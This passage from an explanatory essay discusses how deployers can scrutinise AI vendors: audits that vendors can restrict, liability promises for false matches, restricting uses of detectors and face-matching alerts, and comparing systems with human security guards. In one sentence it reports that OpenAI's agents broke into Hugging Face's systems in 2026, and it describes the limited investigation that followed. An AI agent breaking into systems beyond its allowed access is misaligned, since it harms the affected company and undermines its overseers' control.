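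The last item matters because a vendor can invite auditors in and still restrict them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A retailer that read only "independently investigated" would not know about those limits.

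Vendor liability works without anyone seeing the model. Suppose a vendor sends 50,000 alerts a month, advertises that 99.98% are correct, and promises to pay £1,000 for each false match. If the advertised figure is true, the vendor pays £10,000 a month. If 5% of the alerts are wrong, it pays up to £2.5 million. A vendor that believes its own figure can afford to make the promise, so a refusal suggests that it doubts the figure. The promise works only if people find out about false matches and can prove them, and it would not cover people like Byron Long, whom the software matched correctly to a false entry.

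Finally, the deployer can refuse to buy the system, or buy it but rule out some uses. If a vendor forbids testing of its detector and gives no notice of updates, a university has no good basis for putting the detector's score before a disciplinary panel. A shop that can vouch only for the system's average error rate might let staff use alerts to decide where to stand or whom to offer help, but not whom to throw out.

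A shop that refuses to use a system it cannot inspect still faces unexplained suspicion, because security guards who pick out shoppers on instinct cannot be inspected either. The shop should compare the system with what the guards would do without it, and it should count stops as well as error rates. If guards alone make 20 stops a month and half are mistaken, they accuse 10 innocent people. If the system leads to 60 stops and a fifth are mistaken, staff accuse 12, even though the error rate is lower.
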